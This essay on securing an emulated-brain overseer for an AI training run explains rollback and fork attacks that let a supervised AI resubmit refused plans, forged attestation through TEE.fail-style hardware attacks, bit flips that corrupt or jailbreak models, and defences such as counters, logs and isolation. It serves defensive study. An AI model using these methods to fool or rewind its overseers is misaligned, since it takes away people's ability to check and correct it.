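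Computer scientists call this kind of rewinding a rollback attack. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) describes the old snapshot in such an attack as "internally consistent and cryptographically sound". It passes every hash and signature check because nobody has altered it, but those checks don't show that it is the latest snapshot. The attestation scheme for the training run would reject a snapshot from last week because the verifier holds last night's hash. At noon it would still accept last night's snapshot because the verifier has no newer hash.

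### Rewinding, deleting and forking

A full reset removes everything since the snapshot, but an attacker can also use rewinding to remove a single memory. *The Forking Way* (2024) describes rollback in almost the same notation as Sandberg and Bostrom's. Let x₀ be last night's state, I₁ a warning from the testers and I₂ the plan. Normally the overseer would go through two steps:

x₁ = f(I₁, x₀)

x₂ = f(I₂, x₁)

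If the attacker restores x₀ after the warning has arrived and then supplies only the plan, the overseer reaches a different state:

x₂′ = f(I₂, x₀)

The overseer has now read the plan but never received the warning. So an attacker can delete one memory and keep others without knowing where the brain stores any of them, which gets around Hanson's assumption that nobody could edit an emulated mind precisely. This takes time because the host has to rerun everything the overseer is supposed to remember. Removing one message from the start of a forty-hour week would take nearly two hours at the overseer's usual speed. Later messages might also refer to the missing one, so the attacker would have to remove or rewrite those too.

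An attacker could instead edit the running state directly. That would probably leave the overseer in a state that no series of inputs could have produced, and replaying the day from the last snapshot would expose the difference. Replaying x₂′ exposes nothing unless whoever replays it has a complete list of the day's inputs.

In a fork, the attacker runs two copies of the overseer from the same snapshot, and each copy believes it is the only one. The testers might send their warning to one copy and get a sensible reply, while the other copy reads the plan without the warning and signs the approval. *No Forking Way* (2023) points out that the copies must run at the same time, between two updates of the saved state. A second copy would need so many chips that it would be hard to hide, at least at first.

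### What an attacker gains

One program that Parno and colleagues built to test their system guards a secret with a short password and locks after three wrong guesses. An attacker who can roll the program back gets three more guesses each time and eventually finds the password. Similarly, an AI that can rewind its overseer can keep submitting new versions of a plan the overseer has refused. The overseer reads each version as if it were the first, without the growing suspicion a person would feel after turning down forty.

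Suppose each attempt has a probability p of winning approval for a plan that the overseer ought to refuse. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the overseer has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving each plan, the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 99 per cent after 500. To keep the total risk over 100 attempts below 1 per cent, the overseer would have to wrongly approve fewer than about one plan in 10,000.

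If every attempt took a full two-hour review, 100 attempts would take more than eight days and 500 would take six weeks, and someone at the company would presumably question the delay. But an attacker with a snapshot from just before the final twenty minutes of the overseer's deliberation could rerun those minutes in one minute of outside time. It could then make 120 attempts within a two-hour deadline, with a 70 per cent chance of success. The attacker could also make its attempts on a stolen copy elsewhere, where no deadline applies.

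The formula holds only if the attempts differ and are independent. On a deterministic simulator, the same state, inputs and random numbers always lead to the same decision, so 500 identical attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Attempts that differ only in wording may also be far from independent. Perhaps 1 per cent of bad plans would fool this overseer however the AI phrased them, and the other 99 per cent never would. In that case, 500 rewordings of the same plan would have the same 1 per cent chance of success as a single attempt. But an attacker that learns from its failures could do better than the formula predicts. If it raised p from 1 to 2 per cent from the start, its chance of success over 100 attempts would rise from 63 to 87 per cent.

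Rewinding also undoes decisions. *CRISP* (2024) warns that an attacker can use it to bypass the revocation of access, so an overseer that had revoked the supervised AI's access to a tool might return to a state in which the AI still had permission to use it. *Chimera* (2026) gives the example of a computer that casts a vote, returns to an earlier state and votes again. An overseer rewound in the same way could sign a refusal at ten o'clock and an approval at eleven, both with valid signatures. If the attacker deleted the refusal and the state that led to it, investigators would find only an overseer that sincerely remembered approving the plan.

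### How a machine can remember the latest state

In these attacks, the overseer lacks what computer security calls state continuity. A program has this property if, after a crash or restart, it resumes in the state it was in before. *Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) allows only one alternative, that the program stops when it detects tampering with its saved state. Stopping is acceptable in the training run, where silence counts as refusal.

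The simplest defence is a one-way counter, a number in protected hardware that can only increase. The machine raises the counter each time it saves the overseer and writes the new value into the snapshot. When the machine restarts, it compares the two numbers. If the counter is at 58 and the snapshot contains 41, the snapshot is out of date.

Crashes complicate this. If the power fails after the counter has moved to 59 but before the machine has saved snapshot 59, no acceptable snapshot exists and the overseer can never restart. If the machine instead accepts the previous snapshot after a crash, an attacker can cause a crash whenever it wants another attempt.

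Parno and colleagues solved this by storing a summary of every request the program has received. It works like the register in measured start-up. After the n-th request, rₙ, the summary is

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

where ‖ joins two pieces of data. After a crash, the host may restore the previous snapshot, but it must then supply the same request as before, because any other request would give the wrong summary. The program also has to be deterministic, so its random numbers come from a generator whose seed is part of the saved state. An overseer protected in this way would read the same plan with the same random numbers and refuse it again, and the attacker's 500 attempts would shrink to one.

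The machine must also store the new summary before the program starts on the request. Otherwise an attacker could guess from how long the program was taking that the answer would be no, and cut the power before the machine recorded the attempt.

This design suits an emulation fairly well. The summary takes up only 20 bytes, so the machine wouldn't have to hash petabytes of brain data whenever a message came in. It could occasionally save a full snapshot and, after a crash, replay the messages received since then. But if it crashed near the end of a two-hour review, the simulator would have to reproduce up to two hours of thought exactly.

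Parno and colleagues found that protection against rollback added 76 milliseconds to each request: 43 for writing the request to disk and 33 for updating the security chip. The chips of the time wore out after only about 100,000 such updates, which is 28 hours at one update per second. A faster version avoided most of the updates but needed a backup power supply. The researchers also wrote machine-checked proofs that both versions preserve state continuity, assuming that the attacker can't read or alter the protected hardware.

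### Witnesses and logs

A counter inside a machine is less useful against someone who has possession of that machine. In *ROTE*, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) tested the counters in Intel's SGX, a processor feature that isolates a program in a protected "enclave". Anyone could delete all the counters by removing a battery or reinstalling Intel's supporting software. Raising a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and the memory wore out after about a million writes.

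ROTE gives the job of remembering to a group of machines. Applied to the overseer, it would work roughly like this:

1. Before saving a new state, the overseer's machine raises its counter and sends the value to the other machines.
2. Each of them stores the value and sends it back.
3. After a further round of confirmations, the overseer's machine saves the state together with the value.
4. When it restarts, it asks the group for the latest value and rejects any snapshot with a lower one.

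The group has to work even when some machines are compromised and others are unreachable. Matetic and colleagues give its size as n = f + 2u + 1, where f is the number of compromised machines and u the number that may be unreachable. With one of each, the group needs four machines. Every update reaches at least three of them, and at least three answer after a restart. Any two sets of three share at least two machines, and only one of those can be compromised, so at least one uncompromised machine that answers has the latest value.

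According to Matetic and colleagues, an attacker can defeat the system only by returning every participating machine to its initial state. This protects well if the machines belong to different organisations, but much less if they share a building and an administrator. *No Forking Way* reports that an attacker could also fork the group itself while its owners were setting it up.

The people and computers that deal with the overseer could also help detect a rewind. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a program's users jointly remember its latest state. In the training run, each reply from the overseer could include a short hash of its history, and the testers could quote the last hash they received in their next message. A rewound overseer would then receive a hash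 that didn't match its own history. The testers and the training machines would also need to compare hashes from time to time, or a fork could go undetected because each group would be dealing with a separate copy whose history matched its own hashes.

Witnesses can show that a state is stale, but they don't preserve what the overseer thought. Preserving it requires an append-only log, which lets people add entries but not remove them, on computers that the supervised AI can't reach. The log should record the start of every review as well as the decision, because an attacker may crash the overseer before it decides. If the log shows the same review starting five times in one morning, the company should probably treat that as an attack.

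The delays look tolerable even for a fast overseer.

| Method | Measured delay | The same delay at twenty times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's own counters, in tests by Matetic and colleagues | 80 to 250 milliseconds | 1.6 to 5 seconds |
| History stored in a security chip, by Parno and colleagues | 76 milliseconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Helper machines on a local network, by Matetic and colleagues | 1 to 2 milliseconds | 20 to 40 milliseconds |

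*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) describes a later system for cloud computing and reports a delay of 30 milliseconds, or 0.6 seconds for the overseer. None of these figures includes the time needed to save a whole brain.

### Gaps in current protection

Hardware makers have not fixed this weakness. *Chimera* notes that popular protected environments still lack state continuity. According to *CVM-Store* (2026), confidential virtual machines, which protect a whole virtual computer, also have no one-way counters and must rely on an outside party. *CVM-Store* groups changes into batches called epochs and registers each one with that party. The host can still return the machine to the last registered epoch. This erases at most one epoch if the system waits for each registration, and up to two if it keeps working while it waits. If the overseer runs at twenty times human speed, one-minute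 epochs could let an attacker erase up to twenty or forty minutes of its thought. The training machines could limit the damage by ignoring any approval until the epoch containing it had been registered.

An attacker could also restore an old version of the simulator that has a known flaw, without changing the overseer's memories. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a design for small devices that checks both the program's version and a counter in its saved state.

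Counters offer little protection against forks, because both copies can start from the latest snapshot. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) examined 72 proposed applications of SGX in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* and found 14 that an attacker could exploit by cloning. Three of the 14 used counters that protected them from rollback but not from cloning. SGX ties saved data to one machine, so an attacker can't start a clone elsewhere, but SGX can't distinguish two copies on the same machine. The researchers' detector looks for signs that a clone is competing for the processor's fast memory. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed clones and false alarms, was as high as 0.99 out of 1.

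The company could also make a second copy of the overseer useless. Another test program by Parno and colleagues signs a certificate each time a counter advances, and never attaches two different messages to the same step. If all copies of the overseer shared one counter, and each training stage were assigned one step on it, two copies couldn't both issue a valid decision about the same stage.

### Resetting an overseer on purpose

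Some writers on emulation recommend resets as a safeguard. An overseer that works for years will change, and its values might shift too gradually for anyone to notice. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggested exhaustively testing one saved emulation, using staged situations and direct observation of its software. Copies of it would work briefly, then agree to be deleted before their values could diverge. He imagined rival states using teams of these copies to inspect each other for treaty violations. If the inspectors were regularly reset to a saved state, a country could admit them without fearing that they would use what they learned against it. An AI company might accept an outside overseer more readily if it were reset in the same way.

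*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, recommends starting a completely reset emulation for high-stakes decisions and telling it only what it needs to know. Because the choice of facts could sway the result, an institution could brief several copies differently and have them discuss the answer. For work that needs a long memory, fresher copies could supervise and retest the experienced one. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, on joint work with Shulman, similarly described testing somebody repeatedly from the same starting point, which would make emulations in carefully designed roles unusually predictable. She also joked that Big Brother could use the technique to keep people's goals fixed.

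These proposals protect against drift but make the overseer easier to attack. If every review begins with the same well-tested overseer, an argument that fools it once will probably fool it every time, and the company gives the attacker fresh attempts that the attacker would otherwise have to steal. An overseer with no memory of earlier reviews would also miss patterns that build up over many training stages, such as test scores that improve slightly too smoothly each time.

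A compromise would be to have a fresh copy and a long-serving one review each decision, and to call in people if the two disagreed. The fresh copy should at least be told how many times the company has submitted the plan before, because a reviewer who knows it is reading version 41 has good reason to be suspicious, even without remembering the previous 40.

### Telling an authorised reset from a hostile one

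If the company resets its overseer regularly, a counter that treats every old state as an attack is too strict. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, designed a system called REBOUND that permits some rollbacks and records all of them. A small trusted program, the reference monitor, has to approve every change of state. Suppose the overseer is at state 58 and the company wants to restore state 41:

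1. An authorised person names state 41 and gives a reason.
2. The monitor checks that the rules allow this and that nobody has marked state 41 as unfit for use. It consults only records covered by the latest signed hash, so an attacker can't show it an old list of snapshots.
3. It writes the request in an append-only log.
4. It restores the contents of state 41 as a new state, number 59, with a note of where they came from.
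5. It records that the reset is complete, raises the counter and signs a hash covering the states, the snapshots and the log.

After a hostile reset, the machine would be running a state labelled 41 while the counter stood at 58. An authorised reset would restore the same contents but give them a new number and an explanation.

Burke and colleagues point out that if a system erases an old version, nobody can later tell whether an administrator or an attacker removed it. REBOUND therefore lets the owner delete a version's contents only after it has added a permanent marker showing that somebody withdrew that version. A similar rule for an overseer would require the company to record each memory removal, even if the record didn't reveal what the memory was.

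In tests on ordinary software releases, REBOUND added less than a second to a rollback that took about 20 seconds. The snapshots in its storage test were about 100 megabytes, and an emulation would be roughly 40 million times larger. The monitor handles only hashes, so most of the extra time would go to hashing and moving the emulation.

An attacker with a stolen administrator's password could still order a reset that the system would accept as authorised. The reset would appear in the log afterwards, but that may be too late if the next training stage has already begun. Burke and colleagues mention requiring two out of three people to approve destructive commands, but leave this to future work. This requirement seems essential for an overseer, and there should be a way to reach each of the three people without relying on computers that the supervised AI could control.

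### Is it wrong to reset a person?

If an emulation is conscious, resetting it destroys a person's recent experiences and perhaps the person. Shulman acknowledges that his proposals would involve deleting enormous numbers of short-lived emulations, and Salamon thought that moral objections might prevent such practices altogether.

Shulman's main reply draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity. On views like this, replacing an emulation with a copy saved the night before might be no worse than waking up after a party with no memory of it, a comparison Shulman takes from Hanson. He also cites a survey of philosophers on whether a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly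 fewer thought the person dies.

The survey gives limited support, because the person who steps out of the machine remembers stepping in, whereas nobody remembers the deleted period after a reset. Shulman notes that the question covered only a person's future descendants, not copies that share an ancestor. The comparison with a forgotten party also gets weaker as the losses add up. An overseer that did one forty-hour review every working day, and went back to the same snapshot after each one, would lose about 10,000 hours a year, which is more than a year and a half of waking life.

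Another of Shulman's replies is that an overseer could accept resets, whatever theory of identity is correct, much as a soldier may be willing to die for her country. The soldier might even be willing to do so many times if other copies of her could continue her projects. But the overseer who consented is the one in the snapshot, and the one facing deletion has had forty hours since then to change her mind. If she objects, the reset erases her objection. Shulman also expects emulations' owners to choose people who accept deletion and to strengthen that attitude through training, which makes their agreement less convincing as consent.

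Resets can also weaken security. An overseer who has learned to accept them calmly may not raise the alarm when an attacker starts one, and an overseer who dreads them may hide a change of mind from the people testing her. The company could partly answer the objection by archiving the overseer's final state before each reset, so that she could resume later. At four petabytes a day, full copies for a working year would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, though saving only the changes would take less space.

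## Experiments on attacks against protected and isolated hardware

Counters and attestation reports would protect an emulated overseer from being rewound only if an attacker can't read or alter the hardware they rely on. In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that someone who can open up a server may be able to do both with cheap equipment.

Researchers have attacked trusted execution environments, in which a processor encrypts a program's memory and keeps out all other software, including the operating system. Examples include Intel's SGX and TDX, the second of which protects a whole virtual machine, and AMD's equivalent of TDX, SEV-SNP. An overseer's owners would probably want similar protection, at least for the exoself and the signing key.

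### Cheap devices that defeat memory encryption

The attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. The processor encrypts everything it sends to the module, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) call this one of the fundamental problems with server protection, because an observer can learn what the repeated patterns stand for.

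Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. According to Intel, it let them read and change memory protected by SGX. KU Leuven suggests that maintenance staff or a government could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

WireTap, developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is a passive attack. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes how the researchers extracted the key that signs SGX's attestation reports. This took them less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The Hacker News (2025) quotes their warning that anyone with this key can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code unprotected.

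Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The WireTap researchers then extended their method to DDR5, the current type, in an attack called TEE.fail. They took an attestation key from an Intel server that counted as fully up to date and used it to sign reports for SGX and TDX programs that had no protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. On AMD's Zen 5 server chips, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel.

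In the training run, an accomplice of the supervised AI could buy an ordinary Intel server, extract its key and use it to sign a false report about a machine running a more lenient emulation. The report would pass the verifier's check that the signature comes from a genuine chip, and nobody would have to touch the real overseer's computer. The AMD result threatens that computer directly, because the overseer's approval key is also a signing key.

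Most of an emulation would run on graphics processors. Large ones such as the H100 have their memory in the same package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer, so these attacks don't show that anyone could read the overseer's thoughts. But ordinary processors would manage those chips and help verify that they can be trusted.

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes a newer attack, disclosed in September 2026. The interposer silently drops some of the processor's writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. This rolls back individual pieces of running memory, which a counter that only checks saved snapshots wouldn't detect. If an overseer's state were in such memory, a newly formed doubt might never be stored. The researchers demonstrated a less subtle attack, taking over a TDX virtual machine by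 dropping changes to the tables that control access to memory.

| Attack | Products affected | Cost of equipment | What the attacker gained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under 50 euros | Access to protected memory | KU Leuven |
| WireTap | SGX | Under $1,000 | Attestation key | SecurityWeek |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys and other signing keys | Chuang and colleagues |
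| DDRop | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $200 | Control of TDX machines and forged attestation, with more limited effects on SEV-SNP | SC Media |

### The makers' reply

In response to the first two attacks, Intel said that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering or replay, when an attacker has physical access. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation.

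*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, argues that the attacks confirm designers were right to exclude physical access from the threat model. It describes an odd division of trust in which customers distrust the cloud company's software but rely on the same company to guard the building. That may be good enough for a bank renting servers from a large provider, but it is less satisfactory for an overseer whose verdicts outsiders use to check on the company that owns the building.

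A repair would need new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the encryption on current processors with an update. Intel offers a mode on recent processors that checks for altered memory, which can help against attacks like Battering RAM but shouldn't stop a device that only records memory traffic. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks by varying the encryption with every write. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, reports that Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance, and thinks it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. The server version was meant to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. An emulation may need petabytes, so its designers would face a harsher trade-off between the amount of protected memory and the strength of the protection.

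Sakurai proposes checking who holds the machine. Each processor has a unique identifier, and an organisation signs a certificate for every processor in its care. A verifier accepts an attestation report only from a processor with such a certificate. This added about five milliseconds to verification in tests on Intel's products. The check would defeat an accomplice with a purchased server, because the chip maker's records tie each key to a particular chip.

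The scheme assumes attackers can't access the organisation's own machines. If a maintenance worker extracted a key from the overseer's server, reports signed with that key would carry the right identifier and pass verification until the company noticed and revoked the certificate.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection, and that none prevented relay attacks. A client could check a legitimate server but send its data to a compromised one. In the training run, the company's testers might send a confidential warning to the wrong machine and believe that the overseer had received it.

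### Attacks that need only software

A supervised AI would need a human accomplice to install an interposer. Several attacks published in 2026 require only control of the host's software, which makes them a more direct threat.

The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes an attack by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany. A malicious host could run its own code inside a protected virtual machine and recover a private key from a single faulty signature. AMD released updates for most of the affected server chips in 2025. One of the researchers advised operators to consider turning off hyperthreading, which lets two streams of instructions share a processor core, on machines that particularly need protection from tampering.

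In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which exploits the part of an AMD processor that routes data to memory. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it worked every time. The attack let the host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD issued firmware updates, but in September XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another attack through the same routing system, with similar results.

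Makers can often patch flaws like these, though they can't patch against the physical attacks. But researchers broke SEV-SNP with software at least three times between January and September 2026, and a very capable AI might find a flaw that nobody else knows about. An overseer's owners should probably treat protected memory as a second barrier and put most of their effort into keeping the supervised AI off the machine.

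### Flipped bits in graphics processors

An attacker who can't read or write the overseer's memory may still be able to damage it. If a program accesses one row of memory cells very rapidly, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, an effect called Rowhammer. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced this effect for the first time on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. They flipped eight bits across four banks of memory and used some of these flips to alter five image-recognition networks belonging to another user of the same card.

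One bit flip was enough to cut the networks' average accuracy from 71 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. The networks stored each connection strength as a 16-bit number, with some bits setting the scale and others the fine detail. Changing the top scale bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 65,536, so a strength of 0.01 becomes about 655. Flips in the detail bits barely changed accuracy.

These figures come from the worst of 50 attempts on each network, each flipping a bit in a different connection. They show what a persistent attacker could do, and a random flip would usually do less damage. But when the flip hit the top scale bit, eight attempts were enough for an average loss of over 99 per cent.

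Error correction stops this attack. The card stores extra bits that let it correct any single flipped bit in a small block of data. These take up about 6.5 per cent of its memory, and machine-learning programs ran 3 to 10 per cent slower with error correction on. Protecting an overseer would be worth these small losses.

Error correction may not be enough, though. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the same model of card, compared with 16 in the earlier work. With error correction on, they caused an average of one error an hour that the card could detect but not repair, and each one made the card unusable until somebody reset it. They also used multiple flips to take control of the host computer. Repeated crashes could stall an overseer, and each restart would give an attacker another chance to load an old snapshot.

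Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the newer cards they tested, or on any tested card with high-bandwidth memory, which the H100 uses. This is encouraging for an overseer on H100-class chips, but the A6000 also looked fairly resistant until someone found a better attack. Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error correction and memory that counts how often each row is accessed. Administrators could also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the card's own counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

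### Would a brain emulation be as fragile?

Nobody has a human emulation to test, but the leaky neuron model gives some reason to think that one corrupted connection would do less harm than in an image network. Suppose a flipped bit changes a connection strength from 0.01 to 655, and the neuron fires at a threshold of 1. The neuron will fire whenever that input arrives, but it will only send its usual spikes, whereas a unit in an image network can pass the huge value on to the next layer. One overactive neuron among 86 billion would probably not change the overseer's verdict. The simulator could also reject any connection strength that no real synapse could have.

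Bit flips in shared numbers are more worrying because one flip could affect a whole class of neurons. Suppose the simulator stores a single value of r, the fraction of voltage that survives each step, for the whole class. A flip in the mantissa can turn 0.5 into 0.75, which still looks reasonable. With r at 0.5 and a steady input of 0.4, the neuron never fires. With r at 0.75, its voltage goes 0.4, 0.7, 0.925, 1.09, and it fires on the fourth step. Millions of neurons that should be silent would fire. Engineers could keep several copies of these few numbers and compare them constantly.

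An emulation also runs continuously, so an error might affect what it learns and become permanent, whereas an image network starts afresh with each picture. Because brains are very plausibly chaotic, even a trivial bit flip could eventually change the exact course of the overseer's thoughts. An attacker gains little from that unless it can predict the direction of the change.

*PrisonBreak*, cited by Lin and colleagues, reports that flipping 25 or fewer chosen bits, rather than random ones, can jailbreak a language model, making it comply with requests it would normally refuse. To make an overseer more compliant this way, an attacker would first have to find out which bits matter. That seems very hard with a brain that nobody can interpret, but a stolen copy would allow a long search. Researchers could already study random errors by flipping bits in models of the fruit-fly brain.

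### Leakage between machines

Side channels also exist between programs that share a processor. Each program leaves traces in the processor's caches, and researchers have used these traces to recover passwords and cryptographic keys. Encrypting memory doesn't remove these side channels. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) point out that a machine protected by TDX still shares physical hardware with its host. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that recovers data from protected AMD virtual machines by sampling what they leave in the cache.

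Disconnecting a computer from every network makes it much more secure, but experiments have shown that malware on it can still send data to a nearby receiver using sound, light, heat or radio emissions. These channels are usually slow and short-range, and someone must first get the malware onto the computer.

Slow channels are a much bigger danger to the overseer's signing key than to its mind. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out a four-petabyte emulation would take about a million years, while sending a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second. The key should therefore be kept in a small separate device that signs decisions and never releases the key, even to the overseer's own computer.

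### A design for the overseer's computer

These findings suggest hosting the training run's overseer on its own chips in a guarded building, with its own power supply and clock, and with staff who don't work on the supervised AI. Reports would come in over a one-way link, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. Questions and decisions would go out over a second one-way link.

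| Measure | Access level it addresses | Demonstrated attack it would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chips | Software on the host | The attack on a shared graphics card by Lin and colleagues |
| Separate power supply | Software on a neighbouring machine | Leakage through shared power lines |
| Separate clock | Software on the host | None of those above, but it makes slowing easier to detect |
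| Separate staff, none of whom can both open servers and administer them | Physical possession | TEE.fail and DDRop, unless two people conspired |
| Physical custody by people | Physical possession | Battering RAM and WireTap on the overseer's own servers |
| A list of approved processors | Physical possession of some other server | Forged reports signed with a key from that server |
| One-way links | Software on the host, and a stolen copy | StackWarp, Fabricked and Mior, if the AI had no other way to control the host |
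| Narrow message format | Messages only | None of those above, but it excludes many harmful files and images |

The rule about staff makes the physical attacks TEE.fail and DDRop harder, because both need control of the server's software as well as a device inside the case. If technicians can open the case but have no administrator's password, and administrators never enter the building, neither group can carry out these attacks alone.

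Protecting an emulation that needs 40,000 graphics processors would mean guarding 5,000 servers with eight processors each. Intel requires at least eight memory modules before SGX or TDX will run, so guards might have to inspect at least 40,000 memory slots for a small circuit board. Sealing the servers and recording each time somebody opens one would be more practical than checking every slot.

The outgoing link should be slow as well as one-way. If it could carry only a megabyte per review, smuggling out a four-petabyte copy would take four billion reviews. It should also send messages at fixed times, because the supervised AI could learn something from how long the overseer took to reply. The format of the messages matters too, because the overseer has to be able to question the AI, and an attacker already inside the host could use that conversation to receive instructions.

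A narrow format might allow only plain text and tables of numbers, with a limit on length. Software at the entrance would rebuild each message from scratch and discard whatever doesn't fit the format. This would make the program that reads the message harder to attack, and it would exclude any image that might act on a simulated visual system like a drug. The rebuilding software should be short enough for people to check by hand.

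An isolated overseer's computer would still need repairs and updates, including fixes like the ones AMD issued for Fabricked, and each update could introduce something harmful. Isolation also would not remove any flaw that the supervised AI had put into the chips or the simulator during design.

The overseer must still read what the supervised AI produces. If the overseer's owners let through only test scores, the AI would have few ways to persuade the overseer, but the overseer could not ask why a score had jumped or notice that an explanation made no sense. Any format that allows honest explanations also allows misleading ones, and none of these barriers can filter out only the misleading ones.

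## Experiments on whether redundant overseers would fail independently

A company could run several overseers on different hardware and simulators, and start the next training stage only if enough of them approve. An attacker would then have to corrupt or fool several overseers at once. How much this helps depends on how often overseers would fail together. Nobody can measure that for emulations, but researchers have measured it for separately written programs and for language models.

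### The arithmetic of three overseers

Suppose three overseers review every plan, and two approvals are enough. Each overseer has a 1 per cent chance of approving a plan that it ought to refuse. If their failures are independent, the chance of a wrong majority is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03 per cent, which is over thirty times better than one overseer.

Now suppose that a tenth of each overseer's failures come from something that affects all three, such as a flaw in shared software or an argument that they all find convincing. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It happens with probability 0.001, and each overseer also has a 0.009 chance of failing on its own:

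0.001 + 3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.0012

The panel now fails about 0.12 per cent of the time, and the common cause accounts for four-fifths of those failures. Adding members barely helps. Five overseers who failed independently would produce a wrong majority only 0.001 per cent of the time, but the common cause would keep the panel's failure rate above 0.1 per cent.

The figure of one tenth is only an illustration. An attacker would be trying to make it as large as possible.

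### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1970s, software engineers proposed a similar scheme called N-version programming. Separate teams write N programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson gave students at two universities the specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and wrote 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

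Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently at the measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

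Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its results. Others overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The specification did not cause either mistake. The programmers found the same things difficult even though they worked separately.

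Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment used a casual programming process and a small problem that left little room for diversity. In their own study of six programs, they removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not published failure rates, and its 64-page specification dictated so much of the design that the programs had little freedom to differ. A later NASA study of 20 programs, by a team that included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent.

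Knight and Leveson seem to have won this argument, but one of the criticisms matters for overseers. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a system gives a wrong result only when its failed programs make similar errors. Otherwise there is no majority, and the system gives no answer. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard anyone could make a program perfectly reliable by having it abort every time. That is a good reply for aircraft, which have to keep flying. In the training run, however, no answer counts as refusal, so a panel that can't agree does no harm beyond delay. Unfortunately, overseers answer only yes or no, so any two that wrongly approve a plan have made the same error.

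Redundancy still helped in the experiment. The average failure rate fell from 700 in a million for one program to 40 in a million for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the group's rate would have been about one in a million.

### Why hard inputs defeat many versions

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the programs that people might write to a specification, and let θ(x) be the proportion that fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

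P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs. Independence would give p² alone, so it holds only if every input is equally hard.

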